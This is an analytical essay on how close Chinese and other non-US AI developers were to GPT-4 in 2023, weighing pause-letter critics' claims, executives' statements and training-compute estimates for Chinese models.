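# How close Chinese, Russian and Iranian AI developers were to the frontier in 2023, and how to judge the evidence

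## The 2023 pause letter and the claim that rivals were close behind

The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from new technology. A common objection was that developers in countries hostile to the United States, above all China, would keep working and use the time to catch up. Six months would be enough for that only if they were already close, and in early 2023 it was far from obvious how close any Chinese, Russian or Iranian developer was.

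### What the letter asked for

The letter was prompted by GPT-4, the newest model from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 14 March, as Fortune (2023) reported that day, eight days before the date on the letter. Most people first heard of the letter a week after that date. *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (GBH, 2023) gives its publication date as Wednesday 29 March.

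The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to pause immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter explicitly did not call for a halt to AI development in general.

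That wording does not single out American companies, so critics who feared a one-sided pause were predicting that developers elsewhere would not join it. The organisers also thought foreign participation mattered. Six months later, with no pause in sight, Anthony Aguirre of the institute was placing his hopes in a British summit on AI safety, and said in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that it was "absolutely critical" for China to take a leading part.

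The letter also set its limit at GPT-4's level, which critics tended to overlook. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the call concerned a "very small pool of actors", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI Open Letter*, reckoned that at most four places in the world could train something beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. A Chinese laboratory that was behind could therefore have signed the letter, kept its word, and continued training until it matched GPT-4. It is fair to doubt that it would then have stopped, but this matters in practice only if it could have reached that point before the pause ended.

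### The objection as its authors put it

*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) groups the letter's critics by objection. Some thought the signatories were hyping the technology, some that a pause would do nothing about harms already happening, some that no industry would agree to stop making money, and some that government enforcement would set a terrible precedent. Only the remaining objection, that a pause would give China an advantage, depends on the state of AI abroad.

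Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager, wrote on Twitter that a shutdown "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up", according to FOX Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. He added that "our enemies" were hard at work on their own OpenAI, and compared a pause to delaying the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, while Nazi Germany caught up.

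Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review on 6 April that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". According to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, Schmidt also thought people might be understating AI's risks, and wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible and agree on guardrails.

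The technology investor Daniel Petre asked the same newspaper, if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stopped by magic, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop? Or the Russians?" His answer, which Meyer also quotes, was that there was no way they would.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected on the day the letter appeared. Its director, Castro, argued in *The Sky Is Not Falling* that the United States and its allies should continue research in all branches of AI rather than pause and risk "allowing China to gain an advantage". A news report that ITIF reposted under the title *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* lists the technology companies Cisco, eBay and Google among the centre's backers.

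People outside business also made this argument. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the pause made no sense, since "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". MeriTalk reported that General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, told a House subcommittee on 30 March that American forces held a "tenuous" advantage over China in AI, which would weaken if private companies paused.

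These remarks combine two claims: that rivals would keep developing AI during a pause, and that doing so would let them catch up or move ahead. Ackman, Schmidt, Petre and Castro are confident of the first claim but offer nothing on the second. Ackman's phrase "catch up" implies that rivals were behind, but he did not say by how much. Nakasone's word "tenuous" is closer to a measurement, but it is unclear how to convert it into months.

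One critic who did give a number was Senator Mike Rounds, the leading Republican on the Senate's AI caucus. He told Fox News that a pause could leave the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage" against its adversaries. Taken literally, this implies that the adversaries were already level, or ahead, because a six-month pause would leave a country six months behind only those rivals that had been level with it. Rounds may have meant only that the United States would lose six months to a year of an existing lead. That is a much weaker claim, which would hold even if the adversaries were many years behind. The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, but they gave no figure for the lag either.

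### Which countries the critics had in mind

Nearly every version of the objection mentions China, and a few mention Russia. Petre named the Russians explicitly. Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on 6 April, warned that "non-democratically aligned nations" would use a pause to gain a strategic advantage. He mentioned Russia by citing a declaration by Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping on cooperation that included AI, but gave no example of a Russian model.

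The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, is a less certain case. Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) quotes him in early May as saying that the ones who would not stop were "potential adversaries overseas", but the mention of Russia and China is the reporter's. Sherman repeated the warning at a conference later that month, and C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) paraphrases him as fearing the loss of AI leadership "to China or Russia". Nakasone spoke of Russia at his hearing, but about cyberattacks, and his remark about a narrow lead in AI concerned China alone.

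None of these critics named Iran. Some used general words that a listener in 2023 could reasonably have taken to include it, such as Ackman's "enemies" or "adversaries", the word used by Senate witness Josh Lospinoso, whom Fox News quoted in April. That is reason enough to examine Iran too. But a finding that Iran was far behind GPT-4 would not refute Schmidt or Castro, who had said nothing about it.

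### Models, parameters, compute, benchmarks and weights

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and, in GPT-4's case, images) and produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this in training, when a computer runs the model over an enormous body of writing, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model slightly to improve its predictions. In a shorter second stage, human ratings of its answers steer the model towards being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that its abilities seem to come mainly from the first stage and that the second does not by itself raise exam results. The first stage also needs the most computing power, so a rival short of computers cannot easily make up for that in the second.

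Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Large models have billions, and newspapers often quote the count as the model's size. More parameters let a model store and combine more patterns, but only if the developer trains it on enough text. A huge model with too little training can perform worse than a much smaller one.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the most common kind of model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

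training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text would thus need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. One with half the parameters and twice the text would need the same. That is why compute is usually a better guide to ability than size alone, and why the institute's staff suggested a limit on the computation in a training run when asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean. The relation between compute and ability is regular enough that OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute. It is not a law, because better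 data or methods can get more out of the same number of operations.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A well-known one, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. The main hazard is contamination, which occurs when the test questions, or close copies, are in the training text. A high score may then reflect memorized answers. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the problems in the human exams used to test it, but believed the results were still representative. Many benchmarks are also in English, which may disadvantage models built mainly for Chinese or Persian speakers.

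A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, which are roughly the same thing as its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and adapt it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's weights and let customers use the model only through its own servers. Open weights make it easy to confuse having a model with being able to make one. A programmer in Tehran or Moscow who downloads and adjusts an American model may end up with a capable system, but that is little evidence that anyone in the country could have trained it from scratch.

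### Three ways of being behind

In March 2023, a claim that China was "not far behind" could have meant that it was close in time, test scores or resources. The gap in time, or lag, is the number of months before a Chinese developer would release a model as good as GPT-4. The gap in scores is the difference between the two sides' models on the same test on the same day. The gap in resources is the difference in inputs such as chips, money, data and trained staff.

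People often switch between different meanings of "close", and there is no fixed way to convert one into another. The gap between GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, looked large or small depending on the test. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%, but OpenAI said the difference could be subtle in casual conversation. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 only about a year before it announced GPT-4, but it had the use of a supercomputer it had designed for the purpose with Microsoft's cloud business. A developer with fewer chips might have needed much longer to make the same advance, and one that could study GPT-4's answers might have needed less time.

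Resources are an even less precise guide, because a country can own plenty of chips and spread them over dozens of small projects. But resources do limit what a developer can build. A developer that could not assemble enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 in 2023 was not going to produce one that year without a large gain in efficiency, whatever its executives said.

The letter proposed a pause of at least six months, so the objection that rivals were close behind should be judged by how far behind they were in time. Benchmark scores and resources matter as evidence of that gap.

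### What counts as near

By the autumn of 2023, "the frontier" commonly meant the largest and most capable models in existence. Axios noted that companies and regulators also considered these models potentially the riskiest. In March 2023 the public frontier was GPT-4, so a developer was near the frontier if it could have matched GPT-4 within about six months, or by roughly the end of September 2023. A country was near the frontier if at least one of its developers was.

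A developer has matched GPT-4 if a model it trained itself performs about as well as the March 2023 version across a broad range of tasks, not just on one benchmark. The March version remains the standard even though OpenAI kept improving GPT-4, because a rival that matched only that version would still have done what the critics feared.

One could argue for a cutoff other than six months. A stricter test would call a country near only if it was already level in March. Hardly any critic claimed that a rival was level by then (Rounds did only if taken literally). The stricter test would also exclude a rival three months behind, even though it could have caught up halfway through the pause and pulled ahead during the rest of it, the outcome Ackman warned about.

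Counting a rival as near if it was up to a year behind would be too loose a test for a six-month pause. A rival twelve months behind would have been only about halfway to GPT-4 when the pause ended, so calling it near would grant the critics' point in a case where it could not have caught up. The threshold should match the length of the pause under discussion, because the length of a safe pause depends on the rival's lag. *Pause For Thought*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander later that year, imagines the West on the verge of a dangerous system with China two years away, and concludes that the right pause would last slightly less than two years. The letter did ask for "at least" six months, and a pause might well have lasted longer once in place. Anyone considering a longer pause can compare the same estimate of the lag with the length of that pause.

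Measuring the gap between developers by release dates distorts it. OpenAI spent six months adjusting and testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so the underlying model probably existed by the autumn of 2022. A rival that matched it in September 2023 and released its model the same week would be six months behind by release date but about a year behind in the ability to train such a model. Release dates tend to make a follower that skips testing look closer to the frontier than it is, and one that holds back a finished model look further away.

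### What people could know in March 2023

Whether rivals were close and whether the critics had good grounds for thinking so are separate questions, which are easy to confuse in hindsight. A critic could have guessed wrong despite reasonable evidence, or guessed right without any. In the week Schmidt made his claim, someone checking it could read company announcements, compare published model sizes, look at a handful of test results and consider the American restrictions on chip sales. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had launched its chatbot only that March, and nobody yet knew when a Chinese model would match GPT-4.

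The later record is the better guide to how close the rivals were, but because no pause happened, it shows only how far they lagged while American laboratories kept releasing models. Followers everywhere could use those models, study them and train on their answers. During a pause, followers would have had fewer new systems to learn from, though GPT-4 would have stayed on sale. They might also have felt less pressure to hurry, or seen a chance to catch up and hurried more.

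It makes sense to weigh the four main kinds of evidence roughly in the order they became available. The first is statements by executives, investors and analysts, which were most of what the public had in March 2023. The second is model size, training compute and chips, which indicate what a developer could have built. The third is test scores from 2023, which help show what developers did build. The fourth is the record of later releases, the only evidence that directly gives a lag in months. This record is fullest for China. Russian developers published less that outsiders can compare with GPT-4. For Iran, the evidence is largely the absence of models, so judging it also means asking whether a secret programme could have produced one.

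## Weighing what executives, investors and analysts said

Between March and June 2023, informed people estimated that Chinese language models were anywhere from two months to three years behind American ones. They disagreed largely because they were comparing different models, and some of the remaining disagreement fits what each speaker stood to gain.

### How to use a statement as evidence

The first step is to find out which two models the speaker was comparing. In the spring of 2023, "ChatGPT" could mean either of two models. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers could use GPT-4 from the day of its release, and newspapers sometimes wrote "ChatGPT-4". A Chinese company could match the free version and still be far behind GPT-4, the model that matters for the pause letter. The language and task also matter, because a chatbot can match GPT-4 in Chinese but be well behind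 it in English or in writing code.

It also helps to know whether the speaker had used both models, which few people could do. Baidu at first let only selected users try its chatbot, and GPT-4 was not accessible within China, according to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* Some people got around these restrictions. Gordon (2023) describes a viral post from that March by someone who had asked both ChatGPT and Baidu's bot the best age for a woman to marry. Anyone without access to both had to rely on demonstrations, published papers and what insiders told them.

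Then there is the speaker's stake. An interested party may well be telling the truth, but a claim is weak evidence if the speaker would have made it anyway. Suppose a chief executive would announce that his model had caught up nine times in ten if it had, and seven times in ten if it had not. A listener who began at even odds should move only to about 56% on hearing the announcement. If he would make the claim falsely only one time in ten, the same words should move the listener to 90%. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

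Finally, one can check whether later results bore the statement out.

### Robin Li and Ernie Bot

Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in Beijing on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (Feng and Pan, 2023) reported that Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, spent about half an hour presenting slides and recordings of the bot at work. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes Yu Yingbo, an investment manager in Shenzhen: "So far it's all just PowerPoints." Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% during the day and closed 6.4% down, a loss of about $3 billion.

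The fall in Baidu's shares is weaker evidence about Ernie Bot than it looks. Share prices respond to the difference between what investors expected and what they got, and Baidu's had jumped almost 15% in February on news that the bot was coming. Google's parent company had recently lost $100 billion in value after its own chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement, though Google plainly had the means to build a good model. Baidu's shares had rebounded by the time The Wire China (2023) wrote about the launch a week later. Feng and Pan note that Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations, so Baidu's use of recordings was not damning in itself, but it left outsiders with nothing to check Li's words against.

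Even those words are uncertain. Taylor quotes Li in English as saying that Ernie Bot was "close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4". Li sounds more modest in 牧歌 (2023), *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会*, a Chinese commentary whose title likens the launch to a performance by the Chinese men's football team. It reports him saying that matching ChatGPT, or even GPT-4, was a very high bar, and that he had found many flaws when he tested Ernie Bot himself. If these are two versions of one remark, the translation into English changed a caution into a boast.

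By early April, Li had put the gap between Ernie Bot and ChatGPT at "maybe two months at most", according to The China Project, which added that a six-month pause might be all Baidu needed to catch up with ChatGPT and other American rivals. This is Schmidt's objection with an estimate of the gap added. But Li compared Ernie Bot with ChatGPT rather than the more advanced GPT-4, and his estimate also understates the lag. ChatGPT was already four months old when he spoke, so a bot that needed two more months would have matched it about six months after its release, with GPT-4 still ahead. One user who had tried Ernie Bot gave it 65 out of 100 and GPT-4 90.

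Li had obvious reasons to sound confident, since he was selling the product and told the launch audience that Baidu was releasing it unfinished "because the market demands it". He was less sure when he spoke to his own staff on 4 May. According to the headline of Tencent's *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023), a report of that speech, he said that Baidu might catch up with ChatGPT soon or might never catch up. He also told staff that a company can buy computing power but has to build its own capacity to innovate.

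In June, Baidu announced that Ernie had overtaken the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general ability. If Baidu was right, Li's two-month forecast was roughly correct. But it still would not have helped critics of the pause, because they needed a forecast about GPT-4.

Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Li introduced Ernie 4.0 on 17 October and called it "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". This time he demonstrated the model live, with questions about buying property and mathematics and a request for a martial arts novel. The audience could see that Ernie worked, but not how GPT-4 would have handled the same questions. Li also chose the questions himself, and he hoped to make Ernie a core business alongside advertising. Baidu's shares slipped about 1.5%.

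If Li had been right, a Chinese developer would have matched GPT-4 seven months after its release, only slightly longer than the proposed pause, and the critics would have been nearly vindicated. But others in the Chinese industry still described a gap. Three weeks after Li's claim, Baidu's own technology chief, Wang Haifeng, predicted that the gap between Chinese and foreign companies would shrink further. Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023) reported that Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, said on 23 December that China's top models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and that the gap with GPT-4 was narrowing. Dou was speaking at a conference held by a Chinese state newspaper, where he had no evident reason to understate what Chinese models could do. Neither man was reporting a test of Ernie 4.0, so their remarks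 do not refute Li outright, but he made his claim so broad by saying "in any respect" that a single clear weakness in the model would refute it.

By March 2024, Li was promoting Ernie's command of classical Chinese, a narrower and more plausible claim. SCMP's *Baidu CEO says its AI model bests OpenAI's GPT-4* (2024) notes that online users had by then criticized Baidu's repeated claims to have matched or passed OpenAI.

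### Brad Smith and the Beijing Academy

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, an American competitor of China's AI developers, told Nikkei Asia in April 2023 that three organisations were "at the absolute forefront": OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed non-profit laboratory. According to ThePrint's account of the interview, he added that the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years".

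Praise for a rival usually deserves some weight, because the speaker may lose customers by giving it. Microsoft risked little here, since the academy was hardly competing for its business. Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor, and Smith argued in the same interview that the answer to worries about AI was not to stop innovating, a position that is easier to defend if there is a close Chinese competitor.

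The larger difficulty is that Smith named no model. He had access to GPT-4, but it is unclear what he was comparing it with. *Microsoft President* (Li Dan, 2023) added the example of WuDao 2.0, which the academy had announced in June 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020). That was a poor basis for the ranking. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) found that WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

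People who had built models with the academy did not share Smith's view. A group at Tsinghua University had developed GLM-130B, an open bilingual model, with the academy and the start-up Zhipu. Dong (2023), a member of that group, wrote in *ChatGLM*, a set of lecture slides from July 2023, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that "our" research on large models was still a generation behind. Tang (2023), in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, repeated the sentence and named OpenAI as the leader in research on general AI. "A generation" is imprecise, and "our" could mean the group or the whole country. The statements are still useful evidence, because researchers seldom advertise that they are behind and these two had direct knowledge of the models.

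Smith's phrase is also hard to prove wrong, because even an eighteen-month gap is a gap in months, and "almost always" describes the history of the field rather than its state in April 2023. A listener could fairly conclude that Microsoft's president took Chinese research seriously, but not that anyone in Beijing could match GPT-4 by October.

### Analysts who thought the gap was large

Two remarks by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, together put him closer to Smith than to the sceptics, though he is sometimes counted among those who saw a wide gap. On 3 April he told Newsweek that China's major technology companies "are behind" American ones in building and fielding large language models, but he gave no figure (Fung and Commander, 2023, *America Pausing AI Sparks Concerns About China Making Gains*). On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast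 *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, he described China as "in many cases only a few months behind" breakthroughs such as ChatGPT, which is compatible with the first remark. Scharre had no model to sell, but he had just published a book on AI and great-power competition. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of the book, broadly places him with those who wanted America to step up its efforts against China.

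Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding were more definite, writing in Foreign Affairs in June 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by years rather than months. Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years at least. The article was meant to show that fear of China was a bad reason not to regulate AI in the United States, according to *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University think tank where Toner worked.

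Some of their reasons concerned the models. WuDao 2.0 had impressed people with its size, which is weak evidence of ability, and early users of Ernie Bot had seen it struggle with simple arithmetic and translation. Other reasons concerned the conditions under which Chinese developers worked. They relied heavily on American chips, and censorship forced them to restrict what a chatbot could discuss. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of both their training data and their models' output.

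Their most important argument for the pause debate was that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress by reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. If the leaders slowed down, Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too. This contradicts the idea that a rival would use a six-month pause to catch up, although it could still have copied GPT-4.

All three authors also had a stake, because they were arguing for regulation and a large gap helped their case as much as a small one helped Smith's. Toner had become a leading advocate of regulating AI and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, according to The Wire China's *Helen Toner on Setting the Rules for AI* (2024). Her board seat put her in a better position than most to know what OpenAI had, but the estimate of two or three years came from researchers whom the article did not name, and outsiders could not check what they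 had compared. The estimate proved too long, since Chinese models matched the original GPT-4 in 2024, less than two years after its release.

In April, two of the same authors, Ding and Xiao, had reached a quite different judgement. They surveyed 26 Chinese models and found the best of them "not far behind" the West. They based this on parameter counts and older tests of English, and the models dated from 2020 to 2022. GPT-4 came out after the period they covered, and most of their sample predated ChatGPT. Both judgements are therefore defensible, but a reader who saw only the April one would have got the wrong idea about March 2023.

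Ding argues more generally that Western observers keep overrating Chinese AI. In 2019 he told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that China's prowess was exaggerated. *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with Ding from June 2023, traces the habit partly to 2017, when Beijing made AI a national priority and many people abroad mistook the plan for an achievement. Each new model then set off the same excitement, and WuDao 2.0 was soon forgotten. These false alarms are a good reason to discount the next one, but they do not show how large the gap is. Ding may also be slow to notice if his view stops being true, because he has held it for years.

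The interview's figure for how long Chinese laboratories took to match GPT-3 is better evidence than any of the guesses. They released models that performed as well on various benchmarks about one and a half to two years after GPT-3. Applying that past lag to GPT-4 would have predicted a Chinese match between September 2024 and March 2025. Ding also had a reason to think that money and chips alone would not shorten the wait. Much of ChatGPT's improvement over GPT-3 came from training on human ratings of its answers, and he had seen nothing like that in the 26 models he reviewed. However, his sample ended in 2022, and he thought the general principle looked easy to copy, even if the engineering might not be.

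### One founder's changing estimate

In November 2023, the state-run newspaper Global Times published *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation*. The headline credits "industry insiders", but the estimate comes from one man, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the antivirus company 360 Security Technology. Speaking at an internet conference in Wuzhen, he offered no test or method, and his company had its own language model to promote.

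Zhou had been giving estimates since the spring. On 25 March he put the gap with GPT-4 at two to three years, according to China Banking News (2023). Five days later he responded to the pause letter. He wrote on the social network Weibo that a pause would not hinder China because the country was "in all honesty two years away from where GPT-4 currently is", according to Jiang in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. Few statements from the period are as usable, because Zhou specified the model, the date of the comparison and the length of the gap.

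Zhou had a reason to claim a large national gap, although the claim seems to run against his interest. The day before, he had shown an audience a prototype chatbot that often gave wrong answers, and a large gap made a convenient excuse. Investors did not punish him for the prototype. 360's shares rose by the daily limit of 10% before closing 2.4% up, as Yicai Global's *Chinese cybersecurity giant 360 jumps after founder showcases its self-developed ChatGPT-like bot* (2023) reports.

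On 13 June, when 360 opened a model to public testing, Zhou withdrew his earlier estimate of a two-year gap. According to Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, he said Chinese models were now "on a par with GPT-3.5" and chasing GPT-4 at a rate "beyond imagination". 360's shares closed 5.49% higher that day, according to Li Biao of the Chinese news site Jiemian. Ten days later, however, Lin (2023) wrote in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* that Chinese models had got no further than launch events and were not ready for commercial use.

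Zhou's November figure is therefore partly a real update and partly a sales pitch, and it also rests on a different comparison. In March he had measured the distance to GPT-4 as it then stood, but in November he was speaking of OpenAI in general, days after it had announced an improved GPT-4. If China was then where OpenAI had been twelve to eighteen months before, it was at about the level of GPT-3.5, which agrees with what Dou said in December. The Chinese company iFlytek had a similar timetable. One of its vice presidents told Global Times that it aimed to be comparable with GPT-4 on most fronts in the first half of 2024, ten to fifteen months after GPT-4's release. Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024) reports that in February 2024 Zhou still thought it might be hard for China to build a general model that surpassed GPT-4.

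### Sorting the estimates by what they compare

Li's "two months" referred to ChatGPT and Zhou's "two years" to GPT-4, so both estimates, made within the same fortnight, could have been roughly right. Smith and Scharre named no Chinese model. Baidu claimed in June to beat GPT-4 at several Chinese-language tasks, citing a state newspaper's test, and iFlytek claimed in November to have passed ChatGPT in Chinese but only equalled it in English. None of this shows that a Chinese model matched GPT-4 across a broad range of tasks.

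The numerical estimates from spring 2023 that were clearly about GPT-4 or the best American models of the day put the gap at two years or more. They came from a Chinese founder who had a reason to exaggerate it and from unnamed Chinese researchers, and they proved too pessimistic. But halving them as a precaution would still have given a gap of at least a year, at least twice the length of the pause.

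| Date | Speaker | Stated gap | Stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Two years to reach GPT-4 | Had just shown a faulty prototype | Too long; Chinese models matched GPT-4 in 2024 |
| Early April 2023 | Robin Li, Baidu | Two months at most, to ChatGPT | Selling Ernie Bot | Roughly right for GPT-3.5 by Baidu's own account; no bearing on GPT-4 |
| 3 April 2023 | Paul Scharre, think tank analyst | "Behind", no figure | Author of a book on AI rivalry | Right, but too vague to test further |
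| April 2023 | Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, academics | "Not far behind", for models of 2020–2022 | No product to sell | Did not cover GPT-4 |
| April 2023 | Brad Smith, Microsoft | "Months, not years", no model named | Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor; opposed stopping innovation | Builders of a related Chinese model saw themselves a generation behind |
| June 2023 | Helen Toner, Xiao and Ding | Two or three years at least, to the best US models | Arguing for regulation; Toner on OpenAI's board | Right that the gap exceeded six months; too long in years |
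| 17 October 2023 | Li | None: Ernie 4.0 equal to GPT-4 | Selling Ernie 4.0 | Doubtful; Dou put top Chinese models at GPT-3.5 level in December |
| November 2023 | Zhou | One to one and a half years, to OpenAI generally | Promoting 360's own model | Plausible, but he gave no method |

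## Comparing model size, training compute and chips

Technical papers are more specific than executives' claims, which can name whatever gap suits the speaker. The papers usually give a model's parameter count and often its training text and chips. By those figures, the most heavily trained Chinese models published before March 2023 used roughly 40 to 80 times less compute than GPT-4. Newspapers mostly reported the parameter counts, which gave nearly the opposite impression.

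### WuDao 2.0 and the trillion-parameter models

WuDao 2.0 had the most famous parameter count, at 1.75 trillion. English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained and implied that a single program could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. Ding and Xiao found that the name covered several separate, more modest models. These included CPM-2, a language model with versions of 11 billion and 198 billion parameters; CogView, an image generator with 4 billion; BriVL 2.0, which handled images and text together; and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua University. No clear paper describes the full-size version, so outsiders cannot tell how much text it was trained on or how long the training lasted.

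Even a proper paper would not have made WuDao's parameter count comparable with GPT-3's. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) lists WuDao among the mixture-of-experts models. In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture of experts contains many smaller networks and sends each token to only one or a few of them. If a model has 100 experts of 10 billion parameters each and uses one per token, its developer can truthfully advertise a trillion parameters, but each token takes about as much computation as it would in a dense model of 10 billion. The idle experts still add something, because they can store different patterns, but a trillion parameters of this kind add much less capability than a trillion in a dense model. *Yuan 1.0* puts the experts of the time at up to 10 billion parameters each. Baidu's paper *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) noted that sparse models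 like these had yet to beat dense ones.

Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, is an extreme case. It had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, and Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, so the whole cluster running flat out for ten days would have managed:

512 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 864,000 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

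This maximum is less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and real clusters run well below their top speed. Ding and Xiao's figure for M6-10T is a tenth of the maximum. Alibaba had a good reason to build the model, since it wanted to learn how to train enormous models with little compute, but the model's size is not a measure of its ability.

### Training data and the Chinchilla result

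Size can mislead for dense models too, as DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, demonstrated in March 2022. It had already built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. It then trained a model a quarter of that size, Chinchilla, on about four times as much text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper on how abilities appear as models grow, lists the figures for both, and they make a convenient check on the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens:

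Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 325 billion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.34 trillion ≈ 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Both results agree with the totals in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same amount of compute to train, yet Chinchilla did better on almost all of DeepMind's tests. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on about 19. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them, and according to Ding and Xiao, the race to build ever larger models slowed after this result.

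PanGu-α, which Huawei and several Chinese research institutions released in April 2021, had the same fault to a much greater degree. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe a dense model of 207 billion parameters, which they believed to be the largest Chinese language model at the time. They began training it on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips and moved half of them to other experiments midway. The model's errors were still falling when they stopped, and they call it "under-trained". Ding and Xiao report that training stopped after 40 billion tokens, and treat this as evidence that a shortage of compute was holding Chinese models back. PanGu-α was therefore trained on one token for every five parameters, and would have needed about 4 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many, to match Chinchilla's ratio.

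The figure of 40 billion tokens is somewhat uncertain, because the training settings that Zeng and colleagues list (260,000 steps, with the batch size halved midway) give about 400 billion. But Wu and colleagues, who worked for a competitor, also assumed roughly 40 billion when they estimated PanGu-α's compute. Either way, PanGu-α was too large for its training text, since even 400 billion would be only two tokens per parameter.

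### Working out the compute of Yuan 1.0

Yuan 1.0 came from Inspur, a Chinese maker of servers, in October 2021. At 245 billion parameters it was larger than PanGu-α, and it is the best Chinese model of the period on which to practise the estimate, because Wu and colleagues report nearly everything the calculation needs. They give the training compute as 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and:

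4,095 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 60 times as much compute as Inspur used.

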